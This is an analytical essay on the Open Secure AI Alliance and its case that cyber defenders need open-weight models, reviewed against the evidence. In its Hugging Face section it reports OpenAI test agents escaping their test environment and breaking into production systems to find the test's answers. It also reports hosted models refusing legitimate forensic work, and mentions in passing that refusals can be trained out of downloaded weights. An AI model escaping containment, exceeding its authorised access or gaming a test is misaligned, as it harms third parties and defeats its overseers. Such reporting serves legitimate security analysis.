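# Do Cyber Defenders Need Open AI Models? The Open Secure AI Alliance's Argument and the Evidence

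## Open models, closed models and the alliance

The Open Secure AI Alliance is a coalition of technology companies and open source foundations. It formed on 27 July 2026, led by the chipmaker NVIDIA, to build and share open tools for protecting software and AI agents. Its members argue that people defending computer networks need capable AI models they can run on their own machines. Mani Sundaram, head of security at Akamai, a company that delivers and protects websites, said that a defender under attack cannot wait for a closed platform's permission to act. Critics answer that intruders can also use a model that anyone can download, and that its developer cannot take it back.

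A language model is stored as a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which are set during training. Anyone with the file and enough computing hardware can run the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes this file for anyone to download, use and modify, though the training data and code may stay private. If the model is closed, the developer keeps the file private and users send their requests over the internet to a hosted service.

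An open-source model, in the strict sense, also comes with enough code and information about its training data for an outsider to study and rebuild it. Many people in the industry use the term loosely. The alliance's founding statement, NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, reports that SpaceXAI plans to "open source the weights" of its Grok models, which on its own would make them only open-weight. NVIDIA's Nemotron models come closer to the strict sense. *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*, an NVIDIA post of 4 August 2026, says they ship with datasets and training techniques as well as weights. This additional material matters to someone who wants to check what the model learned from, but a team responding to an intrusion needs only the weights.

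### Where the safeguards sit

Developers build safeguards against harmful use into both the model and the service around it. Late in training, they teach the model to refuse certain requests, such as a request for working malware. These refusals are part of the weights, so every download includes them, but someone who has the weights can remove the refusals by training the model a little further on examples of compliance. Gene Moody, field chief technology officer at the software company Action1, told Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA's Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*, that once a model runs in isolation, its safety controls are "just another layer of software", which a skilled user can modify or remove.

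A hosted service can add filters, often smaller models, that check each request and answer and block what they classify as dangerous. The provider can also see which account sent a request, keep logs, suspend customers, and tighten the filters quickly. It can loosen them for security professionals whose identity it has checked, which is known as verified access. Both the model and the filters can refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

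An open-weight model on a company's own servers has no such outer layer unless the company installs one. NVIDIA offers a toolkit for this called NeMo Guardrails, and the French developer Mistral released a safety classifier, Shieldstral, with open weights in August 2026. But the operator decides whether to use these tools, and an intruder running the model won't use them. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts many large open source projects and joined the alliance at its launch, acknowledged in *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) that no single developer can control released weights and that modified versions can be hard to trace. A customer can instead rent an open-weight model from a cloud company, which sees the traffic and can filter it, though the customer can still take the same model elsewhere.

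### Harnesses and agents

On its own, a language model only produces text. To search a server's logs or test code, it needs a harness, which is software that gives it tools, memory and permissions. The model and harness together form an agent. Suppose an analyst asks an agent what a user account did last night. The harness sends the model the question and a list of available tools. The model replies with a request to run a log search. The harness checks that the agent has permission, runs the search and returns the result to the model. This cycle repeats until the model has an answer.

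Much of the control over an agent therefore lies outside the weights. The Open Secure AI Alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, separates the harness, which orchestrates work and requests actions, from an enforcement layer at the affected system, which allows, narrows or blocks them. Harnesses also affect how much a model can do. The Linux Foundation says that systems of several smaller models have often beaten larger frontier models in recent evaluations because of how their builders connected them, but it does not name the evaluations.

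### Why security work is dual-use

An exploit is code, or a crafted input, that turns a flaw in a program into unauthorised access. A responder who finds one on a compromised server has to work out which flaw it uses, what it copied and which outside machine it contacted. An intruder who wants to adapt the same exploit for another target needs much the same explanation. If both paste the code into a chatbot and ask how it works, their requests may be identical. The difference is whether the person asking is authorised, and nobody can reliably determine that from the text alone.

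Preventive work can also resemble an attack. A team that wants to know whether a patch holds may have to write an exploit and run it against its own system, and a scan for weak points looks the same whoever runs it. Tasks such as summarising an alert, drafting a notice to customers or writing a database query are far less ambiguous and give a model's safeguards little reason to block them. Refusals therefore probably affect some defensive tasks much more than others, and most of all those where the request has to include the attacker's own material.

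### What a security team does in an incident

Responders usually divide their work into detection, containment, analysis and repair, although in practice the stages overlap.

Detection begins with alerts from monitoring software. Most are false alarms, so an analyst has to triage them, deciding which to pursue. Language models can do some of this work. NVIDIA reported that in research published by CrowdStrike, a security company and alliance member, a specialised version of NVIDIA's small Nemotron Nano model outperformed much larger models at triage. CrowdStrike is also training Nemotron Nano to turn plain-language questions into queries for its log-search product, and measured 96% accuracy in internal tests. CrowdStrike has a product to sell, but both tasks are narrow and repetitive, so a small model could plausibly do them well.

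To contain an intrusion, the team disconnects machines, cancels stolen passwords and keys, and blocks network addresses to stop the intruder from doing more. The team does most of this with ordinary administrative tools. A model can suggest what to shut off, and an agent with enough permissions could do it directly, but it might take down a healthy system by mistake.

Forensic analysis uses logs and other traces to reconstruct what the intruder did. This stage involves the most text, and a model can decode obfuscated commands, explain unfamiliar scripts and put thousands of scattered events in order. Because the evidence also contains the attack itself, a safeguard is most likely to block legitimate work by mistake at this stage. The analysis also informs containment, because a team that cuts off one stolen account without knowing how the intruder got in may leave a second route open.

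In the repair stage, engineers close the flaw, rebuild damaged machines and restore data. Models can find the lines of code that need patching and draft the patches, but someone still has to test and install each fix. Cisco has released two small models, called Antares, that locate known vulnerabilities in a codebase.

### The founding of the alliance

NVIDIA announced the alliance a few days after news that two OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Stack, a technology publication, noted that the launch also followed the release of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI that performed nearly as well as the best closed models. Muncaster reported that the Trump administration was considering whether to restrict access to Chinese open-weight models.

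The new group built on work already under way at the Linux Foundation. The Open Source Security Foundation develops security tools and good practice for open source projects. The Linux Foundation (2026) launched Akrites on 25 June to give companies a shared response team and a single confidential process for fixing and disclosing flaws in critical open source software. Varun Badhwar, chief executive of the security company Endor Labs, said at the launch that developers had patched fewer than 5% of the thousands of confirmed open source vulnerabilities found in recent months. In the same announcement, the Linux Foundation warned that once AI tools for finding flaws became broadly available, attackers without much expertise would have them too. A month later it argued for open weights, saying that defenders need models equal to those attackers use.

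NVIDIA described the alliance's mission as ensuring that defenders everywhere have "open, frontier tools they can trust and control", but wrote that defenders need both open and closed models. It also asked policymakers to treat open models and security tools as defensive assets, opposed blanket restrictions on open frontier systems, and called for public and private investment in shared datasets, evaluation frameworks and attack simulators.

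Five contributions stood out at the launch:

- NOOA, from NVIDIA, is a research framework that makes an agent's behaviour easier to test, trace and audit.
- SPIFFE/SPIRE, to which HPE contributes, gives programs and agents identities that other systems can verify cryptographically.
- Safetensors, from Hugging Face, is a file format for model weights that prevents a downloaded file from running hidden code.
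- Lightwell, from IBM and Red Hat, supplies digitally signed patches for open source components.
- MDASH, from Microsoft, is a harness in which several specialised agents look for software bugs, debate them and prove that an attacker could exploit them.

None of the five is a model that a responder could ask about an attack. NVIDIA pledged its own models and weights, and a few members have since released small specialised models, but most contributions concern the software around a model. By early August, Amazon had added an agent toolkit and a language for writing access rules. Uber had opened parts of a system that reconstructs what AI agents did, from prompt to outcome, across more than 200,000 agent sessions a day. Akamai contributed research on current threats.

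### Who joined and who stayed out

The Linux Foundation named 37 organisations on the first day, including Microsoft, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Palantir and Hugging Face. A later SiliconANGLE report, *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026), put the founding group at roughly two dozen, which does not match the published list. G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, joined almost immediately afterwards. *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia* (Combs, 2026) reported its membership on 28 July. The alliance had more than 50 members when Akamai joined and more than 120 by 4 August.

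The alliance has hardly grown since then. In late October, NVIDIA's page listed 122 names, including G42 and Akamai, all as "inaugural partners", although 85 of them had joined after the first day.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop the leading closed models, were missing at the launch and still absent from the October list. According to The Stack, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, attributed his company's decision to concern that attackers would turn open-weight models into weapons, and called for mandatory safety testing of all AI models. The three companies do take part in joint security work elsewhere. They are founding members of Akrites and helped found the Coalition for Secure AI, an older industry group that NVIDIA also backed, as described in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and others launch AI cybersecurity consortium* (2024). Meta is not on the alliance's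 list either, which is more surprising because it signed an open letter in favour of open-weight models the week before the launch, alongside NVIDIA, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation.

NVIDIA controlled the alliance only briefly. On 2 September the Linux Foundation announced that it was taking over governance. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) described the move as a way to support collaboration across competing vendors. The Linux Foundation (2026) issued a formal press release on 14 September.

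### The SAFE proposal

The alliance's main joint product so far is a draft of the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a scheme for reporting incidents and near misses that involve AI systems. Its members published a request for comments on 4 August. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat led the drafting. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) compares it to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which takes confidential reports of mishaps from aviation workers so that the whole industry can learn from them. SAFE would collect reports on open and closed systems alike, warn affected organisations, look for recurring failures, and publish tests, detection rules and configurations to prevent them.

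Cybersecurity Dive reported that the draft would give members 72 hours to tell customers of a credible data exposure, four business days to report an incident to the exchange, and 30 days to publish a preliminary account, subject to legal and security limits. According to Virtualization & Cloud Review, the draft also lists possible remedies for agents that reach real systems by accident, including blocking outbound network traffic by default and automatically stopping an agent when the limits of its task are unclear.

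SAFE would give responders lessons from other people's incidents, but not a model to work with. Its value also depends on who reports incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic had both just disclosed that their models had attacked outside organisations during tests, and neither belongs to the alliance. Cybersecurity Dive therefore questioned how widely the guidelines would be adopted. In September, SAFE was still the only request for comments on the alliance's website.

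## The argument as alliance members make it

Mani Sundaram made his case in an undated post on Akamai's website announcing that the company had joined the alliance. Akamai was not among the founding members the Linux Foundation listed on 27 July 2026, and the post was online by 30 July, so Akamai must have published it within about three days of the launch, while the intrusion at Hugging Face was still in the news.

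### Sundaram's post

Sundaram's main claim is that defenders need open models to respond fast enough. Attackers now use AI, so defenders have to work at machine speed too. When seconds count, he wrote, a team under attack has no time to ask the owner of a closed model for "permission to act". The team's access has to be "immediate, open, and unencumbered", and defence at that level "demands open source AI models".

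His only evidence is the Hugging Face intrusion. He wrote that closed AI tools "tripped up the defenders", who had to turn to an open-weight model to contain the threat.

"Permission" could mean several things. A filter may refuse a single request, though the user can sometimes get past it by rewording the request. A provider may ask a security team to verify its identity before loosening the safeguards, which takes time, but the team can do this before anything goes wrong. Or the provider may close an account or withdraw a model. Sundaram does not separate these cases, although a team would prepare for each differently. If the team ran an open-weight model on its own servers, it would not depend on a provider in any of these cases. The model might still refuse some requests, but the team could retrain it or switch to another.

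Sundaram also says briefly that open models draw on the "wisdom of the crowd", let more people work in security, and allow organisations to use AI without giving up control of their most sensitive data. He offers no evidence for these benefits. Much of the post describes Akamai's record with open source software, including a 2025 agreement to host the infrastructure that distributes the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. He moves from software to models without discussing how they differ, and calls the models he wants "open source" but the one Hugging Face ran "open-weight".

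He does not discuss attackers using open models, the cost of running them, or how well they perform compared with closed ones. Unlike NVIDIA and the Linux Foundation, he also asks nothing of governments.

Rubrik (2026), a data security company that also belongs to the alliance, made a more cautious version of the same argument on 11 August. It wrote that defenders' ability to investigate and recover from attacks "cannot depend solely on the guardrails of closed frontier models". A company could accept that and still use a closed model every day, as long as it had an alternative.

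### What other members add

NVIDIA said the refusals at Hugging Face happened because the closed tools could not distinguish attackers from defenders. It also warned that relying on a few closed providers creates single points of failure. A fault or policy change at one provider could then affect many defenders at once.

The Linux Foundation argued that because attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of "equivalent capability" to detect, simulate and understand their attacks. A few days earlier, it had joined NVIDIA, Microsoft, CrowdStrike and others in signing an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), that made nearly the same point. Equivalent capability is a demanding standard, since a model can be good enough to decode a suspicious script and still be far less capable than the best model an attacker could use.

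Members also give different accounts of what happened at Hugging Face. NVIDIA wrote that closed tools blocked "essential forensic analysis" and that an open-weight model helped to analyse and contain the intrusion. Sundaram mentions only containment. The Linux Foundation went furthest, telling policymakers that the defenders could not respond using closed models and fixed the problem "only because of their access to open models". These claims need different evidence because analysis, containment and repair are different tasks, and a team can do much of the containment without a language model.

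CrowdStrike (2026) provided most of the numbers. It trained Llama Nemotron Super 49B, an open NVIDIA model, to translate plain-language questions into CrowdStrike's own query language. The model reached 96% "valid query accuracy" and beat the closed models CrowdStrike tested. (NVIDIA later reported the same figure for the smaller Nemotron Nano, so either both models reached it or one company named the wrong model.) The result shows that an open model can outperform closed models on a narrow task after specialised training. CrowdStrike also said that open models were cheaper to run at scale and that it could use them without exposing sensitive monitoring data.

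CrowdStrike's other figures have less to do with open weights. When it used frontier models with a generic harness to look for vulnerabilities, nearly 80% of the reported flaws were false alarms, compared with about 20% when it used its own security harness. A good harness can improve a closed model just as well. CrowdStrike's most striking result came from closed models. Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview and models from OpenAI's verified-access scheme helped it produce more than 2,400 vulnerability findings across 43 products within days.

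Trend Micro, a security company that joined under its TrendAI brand, made a separate argument about control over sensitive data. Some governments and regulated businesses may not send such data to an outside service. For them, it wrote, open models are "the only path to full physical and jurisdictional control". They can run an open model in a data centre in their own country, or on a network with no outside connection. "Only" may be too strong, since the developer of a closed model could install it in a customer's data centre under contract. The customer would still depend on the developer for changes to the model.

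Debo Dutta, chief AI officer at the infrastructure software company Nutanix, wrote that AI safety "should not exist in a black box" and that defenders should be able to study and adapt their tools. Most of his post lists Nutanix's own contributions to open source projects and safety benchmarks. He makes no claim about speed or refusals.

These statements are not fully independent. Trend Micro and the Linux Foundation both wrote that "openness alone does not guarantee trust", and both posts follow this with an identical sentence listing what else AI needs. Several other phrases recur across members' announcements. The number of companies making the argument therefore shows how much industry support it has, but adds little evidence that it is correct.

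### Six premises

No member sets out the whole case step by step. Taken together, their statements rely on six premises:

1. The speed of the response decides how an incident ends.
2. Closed models refuse some legitimate defensive requests, and providers can withdraw access to them.
3. Open-weight models are capable enough to do the work.
4. Running a model in-house keeps sensitive data in-house.
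5. Many defenders can inspect an open model and adapt it.
6. Attackers have comparable tools anyway.

The claim about speed is plausible, but it applies more to some parts of incident response than to others. Sundaram (2026) wrote in an earlier post, *Why AI-Powered Vulnerability Discovery Strengthens Akamai's Security Mission*, that Akamai's firewalls and similar products enforce their rules in real time on every request crossing its network. When seconds count, automatic systems like these handle much of the response, and analysts have no time to consult a chatbot. A language model is more useful for working out what an intruder did, which usually takes hours or days. A model's refusal can still do damage over that period, particularly if the intruder still has access, but the team also has more time to find another tool.

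One incident isn't enough to establish whether closed models refuse too often. Members would need to know which tasks the safeguards block and whether verified access solves the problem. A separate risk is that a provider could suddenly withdraw a customer's access, even if its model answers every legitimate question.

How capable an open model has to be depends on the job. CrowdStrike's result covers one narrow task and does not show that an open model could investigate an unfamiliar intrusion from start to finish.

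The simplest argument is about data. Logs from an attack can contain passwords, customer records and details of unpatched flaws, and a company may have good reasons not to send them to anyone. An open-weight model lets the company keep this data in-house, but only if it runs the model on its own hardware. If it rents the model from a cloud provider, it still sends its data outside.

The premise about attackers is less precise. Trend Micro wrote that attackers are "already using AI at scale", without saying which models they use or how good those models are. This premise is also in some tension with the one about capability, because if open models are good enough for serious defensive work, attackers can do serious work with them too. The members' argument therefore requires attackers to have comparable abilities already from another source, such as closed models whose safeguards they have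 bypassed, stolen weights or older open releases. If the best model available to attackers is an older open one, a much stronger open release would give them a better one.

### Three conclusions of different strength

Members draw at least three conclusions from these premises, often in the same post. The mildest is that a security team should keep an open-weight model ready in case its usual tools fail. A stronger one is that open models are essential to cyber defence. The strongest is that governments should not restrict open frontier models, meaning open-weight models about as capable as the best available.

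| Premise | Keep an open model as a fallback | Open models are essential to defence | Governments should not restrict open frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed decides incidents | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Closed models refuse or disappear | Needed, at least occasionally | Needed, and verified access must not solve it | Needed, on a scale that matters nationally |
| Open models are capable enough | Needed for a few tasks | Needed for much defensive work | Needed, and older open models must not be enough |
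| Data stays in-house | A separate reason | A separate reason for some users | Helpful |
| Many can inspect and adapt | Not needed | Helpful | Helpful |
| Attackers have such tools anyway | Not needed | Helpful | Needed |

To justify keeping an open model as a fallback, a team only has to expect that a closed model will sometimes be unavailable at a bad moment and that the open one will be of some use. The team does not need new frontier releases either. Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, which was already public, and a team that has downloaded such a model keeps it even if governments restrict later ones. But an old model will become less useful as attackers' tools improve. US companies might also lose the legal right to use some of the best open models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had considered sanctions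 against Chinese developers accused of stealing American research through distillation, the practice of training one model on another's output.

NVIDIA calls open models "essential", which implies that no alternative would be adequate. But most organisations could manage with closed models if providers could reliably recognise defenders and answer their requests during an incident. Open models might still be essential for organisations that cannot send data outside. Members rarely say whether they mean that some defenders need open models or that nearly all do.

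Unlike the other two conclusions, the one about governments requires weighing what defenders gain from a release against what attackers gain from it, including attackers who could not have got the same help elsewhere. The Hugging Face case is an example of the gain to defenders, but it doesn't show how much attackers gain.

It also depends on what counts as a restriction. NVIDIA opposes "blanket restrictions", and the letter's signatories warned against "premature" ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to the letter on 27 July that his company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and wrote that stopping US businesses from using Chinese models would not prevent attacks, since the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. He wants mandatory safety testing before release for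 every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

The two sides' stated positions on bans agree, but they may well disagree about whether a government should be able to stop the release of a model that fails a test. NVIDIA called for "rigorous evaluation" of open systems but did not address that question. If governments had this power, some open frontier models might never be released, even without a general ban.

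### The comparison with open source software

Members often support their case with the history of open source software. The letter's signatories wrote that programmers in the 1980s challenged the belief that software would advance only if companies tightly controlled their code, and that those programmers' work now supports most of the internet. The Linux Foundation says that open source earned this role by being "observable", meaning that anyone can inspect it, find flaws and fix them. On its website, the Open Secure AI Alliance applies the same principle to AI.

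Source code is a set of instructions that a programmer can read. Suppose a login page accepts an empty password. A reviewer can find the line that should reject it, see what is wrong, fix it and test the new version. Other people can verify the fix, and everyone who installs it benefits.

Weights are much harder to read because they are billions of numbers, and a reviewer usually can't trace a bad answer to a single place in them. Someone who has the weights can test the model as often as they like, on a version that will not change, and record its internal activity as it runs. Researchers can partly interpret some of that activity. A reviewer cannot rule out a harmful behaviour that only a rare trigger sets off by reading the weights. Training data and code, where the developer publishes them, would help explain where a behaviour came from.

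In practice, inspecting a model mostly means testing it, and outsiders can do some of that with a closed model too. With the weights, people can test a model more thoroughly and change it afterwards. For example, CrowdStrike's work on sorting alerts, which NVIDIA described in August, used logits, the raw scores a model gives to each possible next piece of text, to measure how confident the model was in a decision. A hosted service may not reveal these scores. Cognition, another alliance member, tested models derived from open ones for security and alignment risks and found that further training could reduce those risks. Members therefore have better evidence that defenders can adapt open models than that defenders can fully understand them.

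Trend Micro supported the comparison with a case of its own. Its researchers reported a flaw in NVIDIA's software that let an intruder bypass a login check. NVIDIA issued a patch, and the researchers then found two ways around it, which NVIDIA also fixed. The case shows the value of outside scrutiny. But the researchers reported the flaws privately, through coordinated disclosure, and Trend Micro does not say that the software was open source. Outsiders can test a closed product in the same way if its owner lets them.

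The comparison is weakest when something goes wrong after release. If a program has a flaw, the people running it are usually the ones at risk, so they have a reason to install the fix, and it protects them once they do. But Sundaram wrote in April that patching can take weeks, months or even years, and Trend Micro cited a 2026 survey by the software security company Black Duck in which 87% of commercial codebases contained at least one known open source vulnerability.

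A patched model likewise helps a defender whose old version made mistakes, but it doesn't stop an attacker who finds the old version useful and has no reason to replace it. The developer can delete the download page, but not the copies people have already made. The letter's signatories acknowledged this, calling modified versions "difficult to trace or reverse".

Publicly available hacking tools are probably a closer comparison to open models than ordinary open source software is. Penetration testers and intruders both use Metasploit, a free collection of ready-made exploits, and nobody can recall it, just as nobody can recall an open model. Security professionals have mostly decided that they are better off with such tools than without them. But a capable model can also write new exploits or adapt existing ones to unfamiliar targets, so experience with Metasploit does not settle whether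 open models would leave defenders better off too.

Members reply that closed models carry risks too. NVIDIA wrote that the risks of misuse "do not disappear in closed systems" and that keeping weights private does not stop determined attackers. The letter's signatories added that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. If someone steals a closed model's weights, its developer cannot recall those copies either. NVIDIA proposes combining openness with strong safeguards, rules against malicious use, evaluation and "rapid remediation".

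The reply shows that being closed does not make a model safe, but it does not show that open and closed models are equally risky. A provider that discovers an attack can suspend the account or report it to the police, as Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* pointed out, but neither option exists for a model on the attacker's own machine. Rapid remediation cannot reach such a model either. Amodei disputed the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite at least as likely. His main example was biology, where a defence can take years to deploy. Software defenders can often act faster, so the example is less relevant to cybersecurity. He also wrote that new training methods might make open-weight models safer, and that testing should decide the question.

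### What members concede

Members' posts include qualifications that Sundaram's omits. NVIDIA called the risk of misuse "real". The Linux Foundation and the letter's signatories went further and called the risks of open weights "real and distinct", accepting that open weights bring some dangers that closed models do not.

NVIDIA, CrowdStrike and Trend Micro also say that defenders need closed models. Trend Micro credited closed models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus with advancing what AI can do, and valued open ones more for their transparency, customisation and flexibility. CrowdStrike recommends matching each model to the job. This position is sensible for a security company and fits the members' evidence better than the claim that defence as a whole "demands" open models.

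Sundaram asked for "unencumbered" access, while NVIDIA wants open models to come with strong safeguards. Defenders and attackers who run a model privately can both decide how many safeguards to keep.

### What members stand to gain

Most of the companies making the argument sell products or services used with open models. NVIDIA sells the chips that AI models run on. An organisation that runs its own model has to buy or rent hardware, so wider use of open models would probably bring NVIDIA more customers and make it less dependent on a few large AI developers. Trend Micro's post promotes its product for running open models in private data centres. CrowdStrike builds open models into its security services, and Nutanix sells software for running AI on a company's own infrastructure. These interests don't make the companies' claims false, but they are good commercial reasons to emphasise the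 benefits of open models.

Akamai's interests are more mixed because it sells both security and cloud computing, including services for running AI models. Akamai (2026) reported first-quarter revenue of $1.074 billion, including $590 million from security. Cloud infrastructure brought in only $95 million, but that was 40% more than a year earlier. Akamai could sell more of these cloud services if more companies ran open models.

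But Akamai's biggest announced cloud deals of 2026 were with a closed-model developer. In May, Akamai said that an unnamed American AI company had committed to spend $1.8 billion over seven years. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Inks $1.8 Billion Computing Deal With Akamai* (2026) identified the customer as Anthropic, citing people familiar with the matter. On 24 September, two months after Sundaram's post, the two companies signed an $11.6 billion cloud deal, worth nearly eleven times Akamai's first-quarter revenue. KSL's *Akamai signs $11.6 billion cloud deal with Anthropic* reported that Akamai also issued a warrant that could give Anthropic a stake of up to 5%, and that Akamai's shares rose 22% in extended trading. *Anthropic teams up with Akamai in $11.6bn cloud partnership* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the deal would help Anthropic meet growing demand for general-purpose processors.

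Akamai therefore makes money whether its customers choose open or closed models. Its commercial interests don't fully explain why Sundaram criticised closed platforms in July, when Anthropic was apparently already an important customer.

### Akamai's use of a closed model

Akamai had also been using one of Anthropic's most restricted models, Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026 it joined Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the model. Sundaram wrote on 10 April that Akamai was using the model to look for vulnerabilities in its own systems. He called its abilities "remarkable and genuinely useful for vulnerability discovery" and said that Akamai would treat as an asset any tool that helped it find and fix weaknesses faster.

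A month later, *Advancing Collective Defense with Project Glasswing* (Maudsley, 2026) praised Anthropic as a leader in responsible AI development. Greg Maudsley, who runs marketing for Akamai's security products, wrote that Akamai was proud to take part. He quoted its chief security officer, Boaz Gelbord, as saying that the company was testing critical parts of its code for unknown flaws. Neither post contains a complaint about depending on Anthropic for access.

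A company can reasonably use a closed model to look for flaws in advance, when a delay does little harm, and still want a model it controls for responding to an attack. Akamai's choices in April and July are consistent in that sense.

A more difficult conflict concerns who should have powerful models, and when. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview partly to give defenders a head start before models with similar abilities spread. Sundaram explicitly agreed. But an open-weight release gives defenders no head start, because attackers get the model on the same day. Sundaram could argue that the situation had changed by July, since Kimi K3 had shown that open-weight models were close behind the best closed ones. Or he might want open models in general but still support a delay for the most dangerous. He did not address the question in his July post.

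### Is the alliance mainly a lobbying effort?

Platformer wrote that the alliance "should mostly be seen as a lobbying effort", intended to present open models as safety tools while regulators considered limiting them. The author disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic. Another item in the same newsletter said there was a clear argument for keeping open models available to defenders, but that a freely available model as capable as Mythos might plausibly help hackers more than defenders.

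The timing fits this interpretation. The open letter appeared on 24 July, soon after the US government said it would investigate Chinese developers, and the alliance launched three days later. The letter had 235 signatories by 2 August. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) read it as an attempt to discourage the US government from banning or limiting open-weight models, and thought the concern behind it reasonable. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) described the alliance's launch as NVIDIA stepping up the same campaign.

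John Strand, owner of the security firm Black Hills Information Security, told Muncaster that many new AI security initiatives were trying to set industry standards before governments stepped in with laws. The alliance is open about its political aims. NVIDIA's launch post has a section addressed to policymakers, and the alliance invites members on its website to "help shape guidance for policymakers and regulators".

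But members have also released working software and drafted an incident-reporting scheme, which would be a lot of effort if their only aim were to lobby. Much of that software also works with closed models, so defenders could still use it if governments restricted open frontier models.

Some companies that sell mostly closed models also support the letter. Google and OpenAI signed it after it was published, although neither joined the alliance. Platformer reported that OpenAI had lobbied in Washington for restrictions on Chinese open models, and that Anthropic had lobbied for restrictions on open models too. Anthropic's reported lobbying is hard to reconcile with Amodei's statement unless the restrictions it sought stopped short of a ban.

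## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

Alliance members' main evidence that closed models can fail defenders is a single incident, the intrusion at Hugging Face. In July 2026, OpenAI was running an internal test of the hacking ability of models with reduced safeguards when the models left the test environment and reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face's production systems to look for the test's answers.

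Both companies have since published long accounts of what happened, so readers can check what the open model did for the defenders and when.

### The sequence of events

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 July | The agents take the first of the actions that Hugging Face later recovered |
| 11 July | They run their first commands on Hugging Face's production servers |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their network access and their activity ends |
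| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 27 July | Hugging Face publishes a technical timeline |
| August | OpenAI publishes a technical report, and outside researchers publish their own investigation |

Hugging Face published the first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), and followed it eleven days later with the far more detailed *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). On 26 August, the research organisation METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two of its staff and a contractor for Redwood Research.

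Hugging Face dates the campaign from 9 July, but the agents spent the first two days outside its systems, setting up a base on a server that another company's customer had left exposed. OpenAI reported in August that the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's production servers on 11 July. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one small part of the system to having administrator-level access across several clusters, which are groups of machines managed as one.

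Of the roughly 17,600 recorded actions, 7,677 took place on Saturday 11 July, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's timeline by the technology company noze. EconoTimes' *Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security Risks* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood found that about 700 agents took part in the intrusion.

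The damage was small for an intruder with that much access. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the timeline's summary, in which Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents had opened was five datasets connected with the test. OpenAI said the agents had also downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered public models, datasets or software packages.

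For a week after the intrusion ended, neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face knew whose agents had carried it out. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected its own data. Two days later an alert led OpenAI to investigate unusual activity on its internal network. On 20 July it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of the credentials because its intruder had stolen them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, describes this exchange as the moment OpenAI realised it was responsible.

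### How Hugging Face caught and stopped the intruder

Hugging Face's monitoring software uses a language model to triage security alerts. In its disclosure, the company credited this system with finding the intrusion by connecting several signals that pointed to a compromise. The company did not name the model.

The later timeline makes the system look less effective. According to noze, several security tools had produced warnings, but nothing raised their priority or combined them into one picture while the attack was under way. In July, Hugging Face listed several fixes, including a change to ensure that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had delayed its response.

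EconoTimes reported that security staff then disabled the component the agents had exploited and cut off their access to the internal network. The last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, after staff had cut off that access. Hugging Face also closed the flaws, rebuilt the compromised machines, cancelled the stolen credentials it knew about and began replacing others as a precaution.

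These are ordinary administrative steps. A language model may have helped raise the alarm, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that the team needed one to disconnect the intruder.

The timing also bears on the alliance's claim that speed decides the outcome of incidents. The agents gained most of their access within 13 hours on a Saturday, and they stayed until Monday. Earlier detection could have prevented much of that, but a better model for reading logs could have helped only if someone had been available to use it. noze also traced the worst escalation to an ordinary mistake by engineers, who had given a shared account far too many privileges.

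### What Anthropic's models refused

Once Hugging Face had the intruder's logs, its analysts wanted a model to help read them. They first tried closed models on hosted services. The company did not name these models in its disclosure, but in the timeline it identified them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the company as saying that they "refused a large part of that work".

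The analysts were submitting large volumes of real attack commands, exploit code and traces of the channels the agents used to control compromised machines. Hugging Face wrote that the providers' guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". According to noze's summary of the timeline, the safeguards treated analyzing an exploit the same as launching one.

Fable's refusals were probably the result of a strict setting rather than a malfunction. Anthropic had re-released Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards on 30 June, about two weeks before Hugging Face needed help. The Stack quoted Anthropic's explanation that it had deliberately set its filters to block some requests it knew were probably harmless. A request had to "look very clearly safe" to get through, and logs full of live attack code don't. Anthropic's explanation did not cover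 Opus, whose safeguards also blocked requests to examine the logs.

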